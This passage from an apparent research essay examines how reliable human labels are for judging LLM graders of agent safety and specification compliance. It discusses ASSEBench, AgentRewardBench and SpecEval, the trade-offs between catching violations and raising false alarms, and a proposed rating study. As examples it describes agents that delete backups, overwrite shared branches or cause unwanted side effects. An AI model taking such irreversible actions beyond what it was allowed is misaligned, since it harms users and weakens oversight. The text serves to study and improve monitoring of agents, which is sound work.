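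The labels in *AgentRewardBench* are less certain than a single gold label suggests. The 89.3% agreement covers only task success for one agent's runs on one of the five sets of tasks. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, another expert reviewed 30 runs labelled as successes in the dataset and judged that 8 had failed. In one of the 8, the task was to find an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, and the agent had chosen a phone screenshot. Thirty runs are a small sample, but a grader that caught such mistakes would have received a lower score against these labels.

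*OSReward* (2026) uses a stronger procedure to produce gold labels. Three people independently label each record after reading every screenshot, thought and action, and a consensus and review stage then produces the final verdict. This should remove many accidental errors, but the verdict doesn't preserve the three original labels.

Luo and colleagues came closest to collecting a distribution of labels for agents' actions. Five experts each labelled the same 300 records without discussing them, but the published results only summarise how well each expert matched the gold labels. On the 50 records from ASSEBench's main safety set, the experts matched the gold label 94% of the time on average, so 15 of their 250 labels differed from it. The same average could come from one expert dissenting on each of 15 records, which would suggest occasional slips, or from all five rejecting the gold label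 on three records, which would cast doubt on those gold labels.

Some validations ask people to review a grader's verdicts instead of judging independently. In *SpecAlign* (2026), two doctoral students said whether they agreed with a grader's verdicts on individual rules. Someone who has seen a reasonable verdict may accept it even if they would have chosen the other one themselves. The students judged the study's other benchmarks independently, which is the better method.

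### Disagreement about written specifications

The *SpecEval* results are the most direct evidence on how people apply a developer's published clauses, but they are hard to interpret. Three paid crowd workers judged 60 responses, and their agreement with each other was close to chance. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to most responses being compliant, and emphasize that the model graders agreed with each worker at least as well as the other workers did.

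Rare violations make kappa less precise, but they don't force it towards zero. If two raters had marked the same nine responses as violations, their kappa would have been 1. Values near zero mean that the workers who marked violations hardly ever marked the same responses. With 60 responses and a violation rate of about 15%, each kappa would have a standard error of roughly 0.2. Because the standard the graders met was so low and uncertain, meeting it is little evidence that they grade well.

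The kappa of 0.86 in *Reasoning over Boundaries* is much more encouraging, but it can't be compared with agreement between the experts, because each of the three labelled a different third of the responses. The contrast with *SpecEval* may come from the raters' expertise, clearer clauses or more frequent violations.

*SpecEval* also provides only indirect evidence about agents. One of the OpenAI statements it covers is very close to the clause in our example. Under that statement, the assistant should weigh the harm from a wrong assumption against the burden of asking, including when an action is difficult to reverse, such as a financial transaction. But the audit tested the statement on written replies, where the worst result is a bad answer.

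*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* measures disagreement between models, both in how they respond and in how they judge responses, rather than disagreement among people. The study looked for prompts to which models respond very differently, and found that on these prompts OpenAI's models were 5 to 13 times as likely to frequently violate their own specification. It also found the moderate agreement between three model graders mentioned earlier. The three graders may disagree about a clause that people find clear, or agree because they share a misreading. Their disagreement is useful for finding clauses that people should look at, but it can't replace a flag share.

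### Rare violations and unequal errors

About 55% of the records in ASSEBench's main safety set are unsafe. Real violations are often much rarer. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, the grader found unnecessary changes to the environment in 0% to 10% of code-writing runs, depending on the agent and model.

This greatly changes what a grader's accuracy means. With AgentAuditor, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking caught 91% of the unsafe records in the safety set, and its published precision implies that it wrongly flagged about 10% of the safe ones. At the same error rates, if 100 of 10,000 episodes were violations, it would catch 91 of them and raise about 980 false alarms, so only about one flag in 12 would be correct. If each false alarm makes the agent ask an unnecessary question, the grader would be worth using only if a missed violation were at least 11 times as bad as an unnecessary question.

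*AgentRewardBench* shows the same problem in real data. When GPT-4o mini, acting as the grader, said an agent had caused side effects, the expert agreed only about 7% of the time, whichever version of the final page the grader received. The grader found between 32% and 76% of the side effects the experts had marked. Newer graders may do much better, but a developer would learn this only by measuring misses and false alarms separately. Luo and colleagues accept that missing an unsafe action is usually worse than a false alarm, yet their main measures, accuracy and F1, count the two errors equally.

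The records in ASSEBench's safety set are also short, averaging between 115 and 550 tokens depending on the type of task. A grader that does well on them may still miss one bad command in a log of many thousands of tokens.

### Strict and lenient labels

Unlike most text datasets, ASSEBench has two labels for each ambiguous record, one under a strict standard and one under a lenient standard. Its experts flagged a record as ambiguous if the harm was borderline, if reasonable people could judge it differently, or if the record didn't show what happened. Under the strict standard, a record is unsafe if any plausible interpretation could lead to harm. Under the lenient standard, it is safe unless there is clear and direct evidence of significant harm.

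In one ambiguous record, a user asks how to get around a filter that blocks links to pirated films. The agent won't provide links but explains what VPNs are for. The strict label is "unsafe" because the explanation could help the user, and the lenient label is "safe" because the agent refused the harmful part of the request.

Of the 1,476 safety records, 835 are unsafe under the strict standard and 575 under the lenient one. The experts originally labelled 806 unsafe, which is much closer to the strict count, so they had mostly labelled doubtful records unsafe. Switching from the strict to the lenient standard reduces the number of unsafe records from 89 to 37 of 113 for agents that control devices, but only from 62 to 60 of 96 for web browsing.

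It can also change which grader looks better, as the accuracy figures below show.

| Grader | Strict | Lenient | Strict, with AgentAuditor | Lenient, with AgentAuditor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.5% | 74.1% | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 68.0% | 82.6% | 91.3% | 91.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.2% | 90.0% | 86.5% | 93.8% |

Without AgentAuditor, the graders received the same general prompt for both sets of labels, so the first two columns mainly show which standard each model applies by default. Claude was the best of the three under the strict standard and the worst under the lenient one. AgentAuditor selects 72 representative records and has the grader write reasoning that leads to each record's known label. It then gives the grader the three most similar examples for each new record. The method improved accuracy under both standards, which suggests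 a developer can teach a grader a chosen standard with a few dozen labelled cases.

Strict and lenient labels are a substitute for a distribution that requires only a few experts instead of a large panel. Together they sort actions into clear violations, clearly permitted actions and disputed ones. In our example, they might give the following result.

| Action | Flag share | Strict | Lenient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
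| Deleting a backup | 1.0 | Violation | Violation |
| Emailing an outside client | 0.8 | Violation | Permitted |
| Overwriting a shared code branch | 0.6 | Violation | Permitted |
| Archiving 200 old emails | 0.3 | Violation | Permitted |
| Renaming a local draft | 0.0 | Permitted | Permitted |

The three disputed actions receive the same pair of labels, although 80% of people object to one and 30% to another. A developer who wants the agent to ask when at least half of people would object can't apply that cutoff using these labels. The agent would stop too often under the strict standard and too rarely under the lenient one.

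The labels also depend on the experts' guesses about what other people might find plausible. If the experts all consider an action clear, they don't flag it as ambiguous, and it keeps one label even if half of users would disagree with that label. The ambiguous group also includes both actions where the rules are vague and actions where information is missing, and these problems need different remedies.

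### A study that would fill the gap

None of these studies has published enough ratings of the same agent action to measure accurately what share of raters would flag it. *AgentAuditor* reports the largest panel of the safety studies, with five experts, but even five labels per record would leave a typical error of 22 percentage points on an evenly split action. There seems to be no set of agent actions comparable to the inference items with 100 labels each. It is therefore still unknown whether people split over agents' actions as they do over sentences.

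A study of moderate size could test whether these results hold for graders of agent behaviour. It would cover one or two clauses, including one about irreversible actions, and collect records from several agents and models, as *OSReward* does, so that the results don't depend on how one agent behaves. A panel of 30 people would rate each of 120 actions: 40 drawn at random from ordinary use, 40 that look like clear violations and 40 on which model graders disagree. With 30 ratings, if 60% of people would flag an action, the typical error in the panel's estimate of that share would be nine percentage points. Another 360 random actions would get one rating each, to improve the estimate of false alarms in ordinary use.

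The researchers need to seek out violations. If 1% of actions were violations, they would have to draw about 4,000 actions at random to find 40 violations. That sample would let them measure a 90% catch rate with a standard error of about five percentage points. They should record how they selected each action so that they can reweight the results to reflect ordinary use.

To save time, raters would see a short fact sheet instead of the full log. It would list the user's request, the action, the relevant steps and anything a program can check, such as whether another copy exists. At five minutes per rating, the 3,960 ratings would take 330 hours. A separate group would read the full logs for 20 of the actions, to test whether the fact sheets change people's verdicts.

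Each person would rate about 30 actions, so the study would need around 130 people. Some should be engineers and others ordinary users of agents. They would answer these questions in order:

1. Can anyone restore the original state, and how long would it take?
2. Does the action break the clause, yes or no?
3. Which of the two verdicts could you reasonably defend?
4. How much harm could the action do if the user didn't want it?
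5. What is the main reason for your verdict?

Raters would repeat a tenth of their ratings a month later, to distinguish firm disagreement from indecision. The people who wrote the clause would judge the same actions separately. Another group would judge some episodes as a whole, to test whether a grader's verdicts on individual steps, when combined, match that group's verdicts.

The graders would receive the same fact sheets and answer the second and third questions, with a probability for the second. The researchers would then compare how several measures rank them:

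- squared error from the flag share, after subtracting the noise floor
- calibration against individual ratings, weighted back to ordinary use
- squared error on the verdicts that people find defensible
- misses on actions that nearly everyone flags, and false alarms on actions that hardly anyone does
- expected loss, with the harm ratings used to set the cost of a miss

The comparison should include two simple baselines, one that always gives the average flag share, like grader C, and one that always gives the majority verdict, like grader A.

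If raters nearly always agree once they have the facts, a gold label will be enough for most actions, and much of the evidence from text labelling will matter less for agents. If raters still disagree about the disputed actions and give the same verdicts a month later, graders of agents will need the same distributional targets as graders of text, which record how raters' verdicts are divided. The researchers should publish every rating with an anonymous identifier for the rater, because readers can't tell from averages like those in *AgentAuditor* which of these is true.
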